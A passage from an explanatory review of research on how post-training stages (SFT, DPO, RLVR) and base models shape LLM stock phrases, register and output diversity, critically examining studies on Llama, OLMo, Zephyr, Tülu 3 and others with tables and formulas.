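The 400 recruits came from English-speaking parts of the Global South, mostly in Africa, because AI companies often hire raters there. Each was asked to choose the better abstract in 20 pairs, and five more items checked attention and language skills. Nearly half the recruits failed the attention checks, rushed or stopped early, which left 4,039 ratings. Raters chose the word-heavy version in 52.4 percent of these.

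Juzek and Ward report this as a highly significant preference, but their main test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though they came from 213 people who rated about 19 pairs each. They also fitted a regression that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same estimate, 52.4 percent, but the significance test they report compares this with zero instead of 50 percent. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly 49.3 to 55.5 percent. Since the interval includes 50, the experiment doesn't establish that raters prefer these words.

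The word with the largest increase was "nuanced". Word-heavy abstracts containing it won only 46.6 percent of the ratings in their pairs, compared with 54.5 percent for word-heavy abstracts in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants noticed the word and disliked it. In their earlier experiment with 201 recruits in India, reported in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024), participants also tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, though the overall result was inconclusive. People who rated answers before these words became notorious may have reacted differently, but neither experiment can test that.

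Even a clear preference among raters wouldn't show that human feedback caused the increase, because SFT also happens between Base and Instruct. If "underscore" is common in the SFT example answers, the model will use it often before preference training begins. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that the two versions also differ in instruction tuning, safety training and preparation for using software tools, but set these aside because they know of no evidence that any of them causes overuse. That lack of evidence doesn't rule out SFT, especially since SFT trains the model to reproduce the wording of its examples.

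Their earlier study was more cautious. It compared Llama 2 Base with Llama 2 Chat, the assistant version, on 10,000 human-written abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites of them. It measured per-word entropy, which they interpret as how unexpected a text is to a model.

| Text | Llama 2 Base | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT abstracts | 1.633 | 0.886 |

Llama's base model predicted the two kinds of text about equally well, whereas the chat version predicted ChatGPT's prose better. Meta's post-training had apparently moved Llama toward ChatGPT's style. Juzek and Ward concluded that fine-tuning and human feedback might both be important, but noted that something other than the overused words could explain the difference.

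The word counts support the claim that Meta's post-training as a whole made these words more common, and human feedback is one plausible cause. But comparing only the base and instruction-tuned models cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training. That would take checkpoints from between the two stages. Even then, an effect of preference training need not reflect human preferences, since GPT-4 supplied the preferences for Zephyr. Human taste could also enter through SFT, if developers choose example answers that people like.

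### Distance from human writing

Counts of selected words cover only a small part of a model's style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared whole passages across more model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The study took 100 openings from each of five kinds of human text. Each opening had three continuations, one by the original author, one from a base model and one from that model's instruction-tuned version. The study kept only model continuations whose length was within 20 percent of the human one's.

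One of their measures is overlap with existing text. Starting at each word of a passage, a program finds the longest run of words that also appears somewhere in a 3.5-terabyte collection of text, nearly all of it from before 2023. The average length of these runs is the overlap density:

overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of words in the passage and ℓᵢ is the length of the longest matching run that starts at word i.

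| Kind of text | Human | Base | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| Fiction | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| News | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |

In every row, overlap is highest for human text, lower for the base model and lowest for the assistant. The drop from human to base is larger than the drop from base to assistant, but the human figures are probably inflated. For instance, the collection includes the dataset of scientific papers that the abstracts came from, so a human abstract may match itself. The comparison between base and assistant is therefore more informative. From base to assistant, overlap falls by 6 percent for opinion pieces and by 31 percent for news.

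The overlap measure shows that assistants less often write long stretches that someone has written before. Low overlap doesn't imply a high rate of stock phrases. "A testament to the" appears on many web pages, so a passage full of such phrases would contain many short matches.

The other measure is how often commercial and academic detectors flag text as machine-written. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the researchers' own test, flagged 98.5 percent of the assistants' passages and 9.2 percent of the base models'. GPTZero flagged 84.5 percent and 2.9 percent. All but one of the detectors flagged assistants more often than base models, and the exception also raised more false alarms on human text. In a separate set of passages from 11 assistants, including Mistral, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, Pangram flagged at least 95.6 percent of each assistant's output.

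By this measure, nearly all of the change comes with post-training, and this is true in every family. But a detector's result doesn't show which phrases, sentence patterns or layout produced it. Companies that sell detectors presumably build them to catch assistants, since students and authors use those. A detector could then label base-model text as human because it is unfamiliar, even if that text has distinctive patterns of its own.

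Linguists have a more interpretable way to describe such differences. Register is the way language varies with its purpose, as between a memoir and a legal contract. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, measured it on six scales that the linguist Douglas Biber developed, such as narrative against non-narrative. Each scale combines features that tend to occur together, like past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns. The models continued 500 English texts, given the first 500 words of each. For each scale, the researchers calculated

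shift = average difference between human and model continuations ÷ standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts

The division is needed because human authors also change register partway through a text. Each model's overall distance is the square root of the sum of its six squared shifts.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closer to the human texts than any other model tested, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the second part of a human text differs from the first. The Instruct version failed completely on some texts, and its continuations of them scored nearly the same on two of the scales, whatever the style of the original. Since the two versions share their pretraining, post-training or prompting must have caused the loss of range. These scales don't count phrases, but a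 model that uses one register will also tend to use the vocabulary that goes with it.

The same researchers warn that newer base models, including Llama, may have trained on text from chatbots. They recommend davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a cleaner example. Llama matched human writing better overall than davinci-002 did, so any chatbot text in its pretraining data evidently didn't ruin its register. But that text could still have supplied a few dozen phrases without noticeably changing the averages.

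### Effects of prompts and filters

An instruction-tuned model given the opening of a text may summarize it or answer a question in it instead of continuing it, so researchers usually add an instruction. Milička and colleagues gave Llama's base version only the opening, but asked the Instruct version for at least 5,000 words in the same style. Anand and colleagues gave base models the opening of the text, usually under a short label such as "Abstract:", and gave instruction-tuned models a description of the topic and an opening phrase.

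These differences can matter a great deal. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo twice with the same weights, once with a one-paragraph instruction and once with the long set of instructions that OpenAI used for ChatGPT. With the long instructions, the model's register was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own register with the short one. Kwon and Zou's experiments without a chat template also suggest that these differences matter.

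Anand and colleagues therefore repeated part of their detector test with identical raw-text prompts for the base models and the assistants. Detectors still flagged the assistants more often, by 50.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Prompting accounts for some of the original gap, but a large part remains. This control is imperfect because the assistants wrote much worse without their usual format. Juzek and Ward also used one prompt for both versions, so their word counts are less likely to reflect prompt differences than most.

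Base models also produce more unusable text, such as a sentence repeated until the program stops, and how researchers handle it can bias the result. Leaving it in produces oddities like the 308 Deborahs. Reinhart and colleagues kept only the texts for which all six of their models gave a usable answer, which removed 31 percent of the original 12,000. The remaining texts may be the easier cases, where base models do best.

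Anand and colleagues went further and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to help select base-model continuations that weren't degenerate. This could widen or narrow the gap between the base and instruction-tuned models, though they describe it as the conservative choice. If detectors tend to flag repetitive text, removing it makes the base models look more human and widens the gap. But the gap will shrink if Claude tends to pick polished prose, because the chosen passages will resemble an assistant's writing.

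In Juzek and Ward's study, GPT-4o cleaned the abstracts by outputting each one in full, so it could have changed words, including by adding ones it tends to overuse. It processed both sets of texts, which limits the bias, but it had more opportunity to change words in texts that needed more repair. Comparing word counts before and after cleaning would show how much this matters.

Even with better prompts and filters, these comparisons would measure only the combined effect of post-training. Anand and colleagues list instruction data, preference training, safety policies and formatting conventions as possible sources of the style they measured, but their comparison can't separate the effects of each. The word counts come only from matched pairs of Llama models. They help explain why Llama shares words with GPT-4o, but explaining why Mistral's stock phrases differ from OLMo's would require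 the same counts for the base model and the assistant in each of those families.

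## Comparisons of checkpoints after each training stage

Researchers can measure the effects of SFT, DPO and RLVR separately if they have a checkpoint from each stage of post-training. Differences between the SFT and DPO checkpoints come from preference training, and those between the DPO checkpoint and the finished model come from RLVR. Such checkpoints exist for OLMo, Tülu 3 and Zephyr, though Zephyr's training ended with DPO.

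The effect of SFT is hard to isolate because the base model usually gets a different prompt from the SFT checkpoint, whereas SFT and DPO checkpoints can share a prompt. Each stage also starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the reported effect of DPO is its effect on one particular SFT checkpoint. The same preference data might change another checkpoint more or less.

### How much variety each stage removes

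Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model along three training paths, with 13 checkpoints in all:

- The base model itself.
- Three Think checkpoints, from a path that teaches the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the roughly 2.3 million SFT examples.
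- Three Instruct checkpoints, from a path that teaches the model to answer directly. Its SFT examples come from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models.
- Six RL-Zero checkpoints, which skipped SFT and DPO and went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The 15 tasks included summarizing news, solving math problems, writing code, writing stories and answering questions about contested values. Each checkpoint wrote 16 answers to every prompt, with about 500 prompts in most tasks. For the Think models, the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the final answer. They then compared the answers with an embedding model, and the score for a prompt was

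semantic diversity = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of the 16 answers

A score of 0 means that the embedding model detects no difference in meaning among the 16 answers. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
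| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7% | 93% |

Think and Instruct end up with about the same diversity, but almost all of Think's loss happens at SFT. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which two closely related teachers write a narrow range of answers that the model learns to reproduce.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, however, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think-SFT checkpoint and not from the base model. Diversity on the Instruct path fell to 38 percent of the base level after the first round of SFT and rose to 62 percent after the second. The rise fits the idea that broader data helps, but retraining a model whose output has already become less varied may work differently from training a fresh one. The preference data also differed, since the Instruct set added longer conversations and pairs judged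 by a GPT model. Isolating the effect of the data would require training the same base model separately on each SFT set, or keeping the prompts fixed and changing only the number of teachers.

The percentages also make DPO look less important on the Instruct path than it was. SFT removed 38 percent of the base model's diversity, and DPO then removed 23 of the remaining 62 points, or 37 percent, so the two losses are proportionally almost equal.

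Reinforcement learning may still reduce variety despite RL-Zero's 93 percent, because a reward for style could have a very different effect. Karouzos and colleagues point out that nothing in RL-Zero's training rewarded creative writing. The quality of the RL-Zero models' stories also hardly changed. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred them to the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97 percent for the finished Think and Instruct models.

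Some of the lost variety was wrong answers. The base model solved 56 percent of a set of grade-school math problems on its first attempt and the finished Think model solved 93 percent, so the answers became more alike. When the researchers compared only correct answers, 57 to 64 percent of the drop in diversity remained for math, but less than 10 percent remained for one of the coding tests. Stories have no correct answer, so this explanation doesn't apply to them in the same way.

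Reasoning before answering could also have made the Think models' answers similar. To test this, the researchers gave the models an empty reasoning block, which made them answer at once. In the finished model, this raised the diversity of stories only from 0.199 to 0.245, far below the base model's 0.540. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that skipping the reasoning doesn't recover diversity on any task. This fits their results for stories but conflicts with their results for summaries, where diversity on one set of news articles rose from 0.091 to 0.220, most of the way to the base model's 0.279. Those summaries were also much worse, so the added diversity may not be useful.

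A study of the older OLMo 2 also found the largest fall at SFT. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, collected ten answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter base, SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints. They measured diversity with a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, which processed the ten answers one after another. If the answers have something in common, the first nine help the model predict the tenth. The score is

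diversity = coherence × surprise at the last answer, given the others

Surprise is the number of bits per byte needed to encode the answer using the model's predictions. Coherence is low when the individual answers are improbable, which keeps gibberish from scoring as diverse. On 150 everyday prompts for assistants, the average score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT accounts for about three quarters of the fall, although the base model received plain prompts and the other checkpoints received a chat template. This score measures stock phrases more directly than a comparison of meanings does, because repeated wording makes the tenth answer easier to predict. But a repeated topic or layout also makes it easier to predict, and the score can't distinguish these from repeated wording.

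### Shared chatbot style and family style

In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) gave every checkpoint the same ten plain-text prompts, such as one about the last phone call ever made, so that differences in prompts would not affect the comparison. They collected 1,389 very short stories, about 20 per prompt from each of four OLMo 2 checkpoints and three Zephyr checkpoints, including Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B.

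They measured how predictable the stories are instead of how much they vary. A second language model processes a story and assigns a probability p to each token that actually comes next. The story's surprise, in units called nats, is

surprise = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

where N is the number of tokens. The researchers used this score in two ways. First, they took the predictions from the other family's base model, so that Mistral 7B scored OLMo 2's stories and the OLMo 2 base model scored Zephyr's. Second, they scored each story with its own family's finished model and subtracted the score from its own family's base model. A negative difference means that post-training made this kind of story more predictable to that family.

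| Stories written by | Surprise under the other family's base model | Own finished model minus own base model |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 base | 1.915 nats | +0.434 |
| OLMo 2 after SFT | 9.2% lower | −0.121 |
| OLMo 2 after DPO | 7.0% lower | −0.567 |
| OLMo 2 after RLVR | 7.7% lower | −0.581 |
| Mistral 7B (Zephyr's base) | 2.105 nats | +0.243 |
| Zephyr after SFT | 24.9% lower | −0.139 |
| Zephyr after DPO | 24.0% lower | −0.325 |

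By the first measure, the typical probability of a token rose from about 12 percent to about 21 percent for Zephyr. In both families, the whole change came at SFT, and DPO reversed a little of it. The change may reflect clichés or basic competence. One of the base model's stories repeats its own prompt and stops in mid-sentence, and a model that no longer makes such mistakes will produce more predictable text even if its prose is fresh.

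On the second measure, the stories' scores kept changing at DPO. This measure exaggerates the gap between the first and last stages, because the base and finished models scored some of their own stories and a model tends to assign higher probability to text it wrote. This bias doesn't affect OLMo 2's SFT and DPO stories, which neither scoring model wrote, and their scores still fell from −0.121 at SFT to −0.567 at DPO.

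These results might only show that one assistant's prose is familiar to another. To check, Nik Khah and Bahreini repeated the second measurement with the other family's finished and base models. The two sets of results for individual stories had a correlation of 0.68 for OLMo 2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. Much of what makes one story more familiar than another is therefore a chatbot style that the two families share.

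To find how much of each family's change was specific to that family, they subtracted the other family's result from its own. OLMo 2's score changed by 1.015 nats between the least and most familiar stages, and 0.692 nats, or about two thirds, remained after the subtraction. Zephyr's changed by 0.569 nats, and 0.261 nats, or a little under half, remained. The high correlations are consistent with this because they measure how similarly the two families' models rank the stories, not how large the changes are.

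The shared and specific parts both arose during post-training, since the calculation starts from the difference between a finished model and its base. A family's distinctive style can therefore develop in post-training rather than carry over from pretraining. The result doesn't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the base model, though, because OLMo 2 and Zephyr differ in both. The exact shares are also uncertain, with only ten prompts and two families.

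The same study tested whether training makes models more likely to choose predictable writing when they act as judges. If it did, preference data graded by models could make each new generation of assistants more predictable than the last. When the judges were asked which of two stories was better, the best estimates showed no judge's rate of choosing the more predictable one rising by as much as one percentage point after training, though the data can't exclude a rise of about five points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The judges were small, and the GPT models that graded preference data for Zephyr and Tülu 3 could behave differently. Asking which story was "more creative" worked badly as a test, because Zephyr's SFT checkpoint chose a story with its words in random order over the original 87 percent of the time.

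### Whether SFT or DPO matters more

Two studies of Olmo 3 differ on which stage narrows its fiction most. Karouzos and colleagues found that, in a story-writing task, SFT removed 49 percent of the base model's diversity on the Instruct path and DPO removed 9 percent. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found the sharpest narrowing at DPO.

The researchers used 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo and three collections of human fiction: 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 that writers wrote from prompts in workshops, and 100 from a self-publishing website. They cut each story at four points and had each checkpoint write five continuations from every cut. They used one embedding model to represent each sentence's topic, another to represent its style, and a classifier to label its emotion.

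For topic, they measured how far each sentence jumps from the one before and divided the standard deviation of the jump sizes by their average. The result is high when a story stays on one subject and then suddenly switches to another, and low when it moves in even steps. For style, they measured variance, both across all stories and among the five continuations of one opening. The table shows results for *The New Yorker*.

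| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Style variance across stories (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Style variance for one opening (base = 1) | n/a | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

The apparent effect of SFT in the second row, by far the largest of any stage, may be partly or wholly due to a difference in prompts. The base model received only the opening of the story, while the other checkpoints also received an instruction to continue it in the same style. When Li and colleagues put a similar instruction before the opening for the base model, its style variance on a matched set of stories fell from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times. Its topic jumps, however, became slightly more uneven.

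The comparison between SFT and DPO doesn't have this problem, because both checkpoints received the same prompt. Style variance for a single opening fell by more than half from SFT to DPO. The two checkpoints' continuations were also similar in length, so length is unlikely to explain the drop.

Post-training moved the stories' emotional content past the human level. The classifier labeled about 47 percent of the base model's sentences as conflict, compared with 20 percent of the human writers' and 7.5 percent of the finished model's. Neutral sentences rose from 13 percent in the base model to 45 percent in the finished one, compared with 29 percent for human writers. The finished model also wrote in nearly the same style whichever collection the opening came from. Finished versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 wrote less conflict and surprise than their base models too, so at least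 this part of the change is common to several families. Those comparisons include no intermediate checkpoints, so they can't show which stage caused it.

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) also points to DPO, this time for Zephyr. The test used ten answers to each of 200 questions about common misconceptions. A program grouped answers that shared enough two-letter sequences and counted the questions whose ten answers all fell into one group.

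| Model | Stage | Questions with one group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Base | 0% | 9.28 |
| Zephyr | SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
| Zephyr | DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tülu 3 | Base | 0% | 9.46 |
| Tülu 3 | SFT | 0% | 9.02 |
| Tülu 3 | DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu concludes from the first column of results that DPO, not SFT, causes the collapse in Zephyr. That column is based on three questions after SFT and eight after DPO. The average number of groups, which uses all 200 questions, fell by 0.65 at SFT and 0.62 at DPO, so by this measure the two stages contributed about equally. Liu's figures for token entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, do suggest that DPO had the larger effect. Entropy fell from 1.175 nats in the base model to 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO.

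In Tülu 3, answers hardly narrowed, and the later stages restored most of the variety lost at SFT. Liu infers that how much answers narrow depends on the recipe. That may be true, but Tülu 3's base model, Llama 3.1 8B, also differs from Zephyr's, so comparing the two doesn't show that the recipe is responsible.

To put the results on one scale, the next table gives the share of the total change from base to DPO that was already present after SFT, calculated from the published averages.

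| Measure | Model | Share present after SFT | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic diversity, 15 tasks | Olmo 3 Think | 94% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Semantic diversity, 15 tasks | Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Semantic diversity, stories | Olmo 3 Instruct | 84% | Karouzos and colleagues |
| Style variance for one opening | Olmo 32B Instruct | 27% | Li and colleagues |
| Predictability of one answer from others | OLMo 2 | 78% | Khoriaty and colleagues |
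| Surprise under another family's base model | Zephyr | All of it | Nik Khah and Bahreini |
| Familiarity to own finished model | Zephyr | 67% | Nik Khah and Bahreini |
| Average number of answer groups | Zephyr | 51% | Liu |
| Questions with one answer group | Zephyr | 38% | Liu |

The four Zephyr rows come from the same three sets of weights, yet SFT's share of the change ranges from 38 percent to all of it. Some of this variation is due to the prompts, since two rows are about stories and two about factual questions. Much of it must come from the choice of measure, because even rows with the same prompts differ. The count of questions with a single group is especially likely to attribute more of the change to the later stage. A question that goes from nine groups to five doesn't affect this count, so a steady narrowing shows up only once some questions reach one group.

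DPO's effect also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. Think's SFT left little variety for DPO to remove, while Instruct's left much more. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's answers are alike, the chosen and rejected answers are both close to what it would write anyway, so training on them changes little. They didn't test this by training both checkpoints on the same preference data.

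The two Olmo 3 studies of fiction still conflict. Karouzos and colleagues asked a smaller model for complete stories and compared their meanings. Li and colleagues supplied at least 40 percent of each story, which fixes much of the topic, and compared styles. They also sampled at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 0.6, which makes unlikely words more common. SFT could plausibly determine what kind of story the model tells, while DPO determines its style. This would reconcile the results, but confirming it would require applying both measures to the same stories.

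Findings are more consistent for the last stage, RLVR. It changed average diversity by 4 or 5 points in Olmo 3 and barely changed the scores in OLMo 2, as expected when rewards mostly check answers.

### Low diversity and stock phrases are different things

None of these studies counts which phrases recur. They measure variety or predictability, and either can change without any change in stock phrases.

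In the Think stories of Karouzos and colleagues, meaning became less varied between the base model and the finished one, while wording became more varied. Semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. By another of their measures, 16 stories for the same prompt went from the equivalent of about seven distinct stories to fewer than three. Lexical diversity, which is the number of different word sequences of one to five tokens divided by the number expected by chance in that much text, rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Some of that rise may reflect the base model's tendency to get stuck in loops, which add text without adding new sequences.

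A high lexical score doesn't rule out stock phrases either. Suppose each of 16 stories is 700 words long and contains "a testament to" exactly once. Only 15 of the roughly 11,200 three-word sequences in the stories, or 0.13 percent, would be repeats of this phrase, so they would barely change the lexical score. But the phrase would occur about 1,400 times per million words, hundreds of times the human rate in the earlier invented example.

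Answers can also have low diversity without containing stock phrases. A model that solves a math problem correctly 16 times will give 16 similar answers in ordinary language. Most of these diversity scores compare answers to the same prompt, whereas people notice a stock phrase because it recurs in answers to unrelated prompts. Predictability has a similar weakness, since "at the end of the" is highly predictable and people use it all the time.

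Stock phrases and reduced variety are probably overlapping problems. If nearly every story follows the same course in the same register, phrases typical of that register will appear more often. The training stage at which variety falls is therefore a reasonable place to look for a phrase's origin, but confirming this requires counting the phrase at each checkpoint.

Khoriaty and colleagues released the answers from their OLMo 2 experiment, which would allow a first comparison of stock phrases across training stages. The data include ten answers to each of 300 prompts at each of the four stages. Each answer is at most 100 tokens long, so there are up to about 225,000 words per stage. At the rate Milička and colleagues found in model-written English, "a testament to the" would appear around 37 times in that many words. That is enough to detect a large jump in a common phrase between two stages,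 but rarer phrases would need more text.

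## Experiments that swap the base model or the training data

Each series of checkpoints follows one base model through one training recipe, so a difference between Zephyr and OLMo 2 could come from the base model or the recipe. Researchers can separate these effects with a crossed design, in which they train each of several base models with each of several recipes, then count the same phrases in all the resulting assistants.

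### How to read a crossed design

This invented table gives uses of "a testament to" per million words in four assistants, made from two base models and two recipes.

| | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe effect (1 ÷ 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base A | 120 | 20 | 6.0 |
| Base B | 100 | 16 | 6.25 |
| Base effect (A ÷ B) | 1.2 | 1.25 | |

For this phrase, the recipe matters much more than the base model. Changing the recipe while keeping base A (comparing within a row) gives a ratio of 6, while changing the base and keeping the recipe (comparing within a column) gives ratios of only 1.2 and 1.25.

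The interaction measures whether the recipe has the same effect on both bases:

interaction = recipe effect in base A ÷ recipe effect in base B = 6.0 ÷ 6.25 = 0.96

An interaction near 1 means that switching recipes multiplies the rate by about the same factor in both bases. If base B instead had a rate of only 25 under recipe 1, its recipe effect would be about 1.6 and the interaction about 3.8. Recipe 1 would then make the phrase common only in a base model that already tended to use it, so the phrase could not be attributed to the recipe or the base alone.

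Comparisons between two developers' finished models usually cover only a diagonal of the table, such as base A with recipe 1 (120) and base B with recipe 2 (16). The ratio between these is 7.5, which is the recipe effect (6) multiplied by the base effect (1.25), but nobody could work out either effect from the diagonal alone.

Detecting small effects also requires a lot of text. With 500,000 words from each assistant, the counts behind the table would be 60, 10, 50 and 8. If the occurrences are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the recipe effect in base A runs from about 3 to 12, clearly above 1. The interval for the base effect under recipe 1 runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so the experiment couldn't show that the base matters. The interval for the interaction runs from about 0.35 to 2.6.

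A crossed design explains the differences between the four assistants, but not the overuse they share. If people use the phrase 4 times per million words, even the lowest rate in the table is four times that. Both base models may have trained on the same web text, or both recipes may have used the same teacher model. Either could raise all four rates while leaving the ratios between them roughly unchanged.

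### Telling models apart by their words

The best-known experiments that swap the base model or the training data don't measure phrase rates. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. They compared four assistants of similar size (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B v0.3) and, separately, the four base models they were built from.

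They gave the same prompts to every model in a group and collected 11,000 texts from each. The classifier was a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers, with an added layer that chooses among the four names. They trained it on 10,000 texts per model and tested it on the other 1,000. It named the right assistant 96.3 percent of the time and the right base model 87.3 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

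To find out which features the classifier relied on, they removed information from the texts step by step and trained it again.

| What remains of the text | Assistants | Base models |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words only, without punctuation or formatting | 93.8% | 75.4% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| The same letters in random order | 38.6% | 38.9% |
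| Formatting only, such as headings and bullet points | 77.7% | 38.5% |

Putting the words in random order destroys every phrase and sentence pattern, yet the classifier still identified nearly nine assistants in ten. Vocabulary alone is therefore enough to identify most of them. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, found much the same in newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1. A simple classifier using only counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences picked the right one of eight models 80 percent of the time.

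The two groups had different tasks, so the gap between 96.3 and 87.3 percent may not mean that post-training makes families more distinct. The assistants answered prompts from UltraChat, the set of dialogues used for Zephyr's SFT, while the base models continued web pages. The base models also ran with a penalty on repeated words, which would itself change how often they use common words.

High accuracy also doesn't mean that the models have different stock phrases. Sun and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on single words and word pairs. The features it weighted most heavily included "including" and "such as" for Llama, and "let me" and "know if" for Gemma. For the base models, they were mostly words like "the" and "to". Some of these are habits a reader might notice, but many are small differences in the rates of ordinary words. More importantly, although the method can help explain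 why families differ, it can't detect phrases that all four assistants overuse equally, because those phrases don't help tell them apart.

### Same data on two bases, and two datasets on one base

Sun and colleagues then ran two swaps. In one, they fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same UltraChat dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. A classifier trained to tell the two fine-tuned models apart was right 59.8 percent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Its accuracy before the swap was 96.5 percent.

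In the other swap, the researchers kept the base model and changed the training data. They fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on the Llama assistant's answers to UltraChat prompts and another on the Gemma assistant's answers. A classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9 percent of the time.

| Base models | SFT data | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 | The same ChatGPT dialogues | 59.8% |
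| Qwen2.5 for both | Llama's answers or Gemma's answers | 98.9% |

Two different base models became hard to tell apart after training on the same answers, while training one base model on different sets of answers produced two models that were easy to distinguish. This is strong evidence that supervised fine-tuning data can determine most of what makes a model's prose recognizable.

Sun and colleagues don't explain where the starting figure of 96.5 percent comes from. Elsewhere they report 99.9 percent for the Llama and Gemma assistants and 98.3 percent for the corresponding base models. Whichever of the three figures is the right baseline, about four fifths of the accuracy above chance disappeared.

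The remaining 9.8 points above chance seem to come from the base models, but they could also come from random differences between any two training runs. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) measured such differences in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*. They trained three base models from scratch that differed only in their random seeds, then had each model continue the openings of web pages. A classifier identified the right model 46.1 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training documents, and the order affected word frequencies more.

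The two results can go on one scale by dividing the accuracy above chance by the most it could have been:

share of possible gain = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (100% − chance)

This gives 19 percent for the three random seeds and 20 percent for Llama and Gemma after SFT on the same dialogues. The similar figures suggest that the remaining difference between Llama and Gemma could be only noise, but the experiments differ too much to conclude that. Suzuki and colleagues used small base models, and their classifiers could learn from up to a million texts per model instead of 10,000, which makes faint differences easier to detect. A proper control would be to fine-tune the same base model twice on the same dialogues, with different seeds, and measure how well a classifier separates the two copies.

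The same experiments give some idea of how much pretraining text matters. When Suzuki and colleagues trained models of three sizes on identical text, the classifier's accuracy was 55.6 percent, or 33 percent of the possible gain over chance. For six public base models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Mistral, it was 85.0 percent, or 82 percent of the possible gain. The public models also differ in design and training settings, so text can't explain the whole difference. But the result is consistent with the earlier comparison of Pythia and RWKV, in which two designs trained on the same text made similar predictions.

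Both swaps by Sun and colleagues changed only the SFT data, so they don't measure the effect of preference training. Llama, Zephyr and OLMo also went through preference training, which could add stock phrases or strengthen existing ones. Measuring its effect would require training each of two SFT checkpoints on each of two preference sets. The swaps also don't form a complete crossed design, because the base models and the data differ between them, so they can't reveal an interaction, such as Gemma picking up ChatGPT's habits more readily than Llama does.

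Judging by the evidence from Llama and Gemma, training models on identical answers can remove most differences in wording, but what the base model had already learned can still make a large difference to accuracy. *Towards Better Understanding Table Instruction Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned OLMo, Mistral and Phi (a Microsoft model) on the same examples of questions about tables. On one test, they scored 26.7, 32.3 and 37.7 respectively.

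### What students inherit from their teachers

The two copies of Qwen were easy to tell apart, but that doesn't show that each one wrote like its teacher. They could have differed in length or layout, or in some way that the two teachers' answers didn't. A more direct test is to look for each teacher's patterns in its student's writing.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained copies of GPT-2 (the students) on the outputs of five open-weight teachers: two sizes of Llama 3, Mistral 7B, the larger Mixtral, and Gemma 2. They replaced each word with its part of speech ("a rich tapestry" becomes "article, adjective, noun") and listed the 50 most common four-label sequences. They then trained a simple classifier to learn which sequences were typical of each teacher's writing, and used it to predict a student's teacher from the student's writing.

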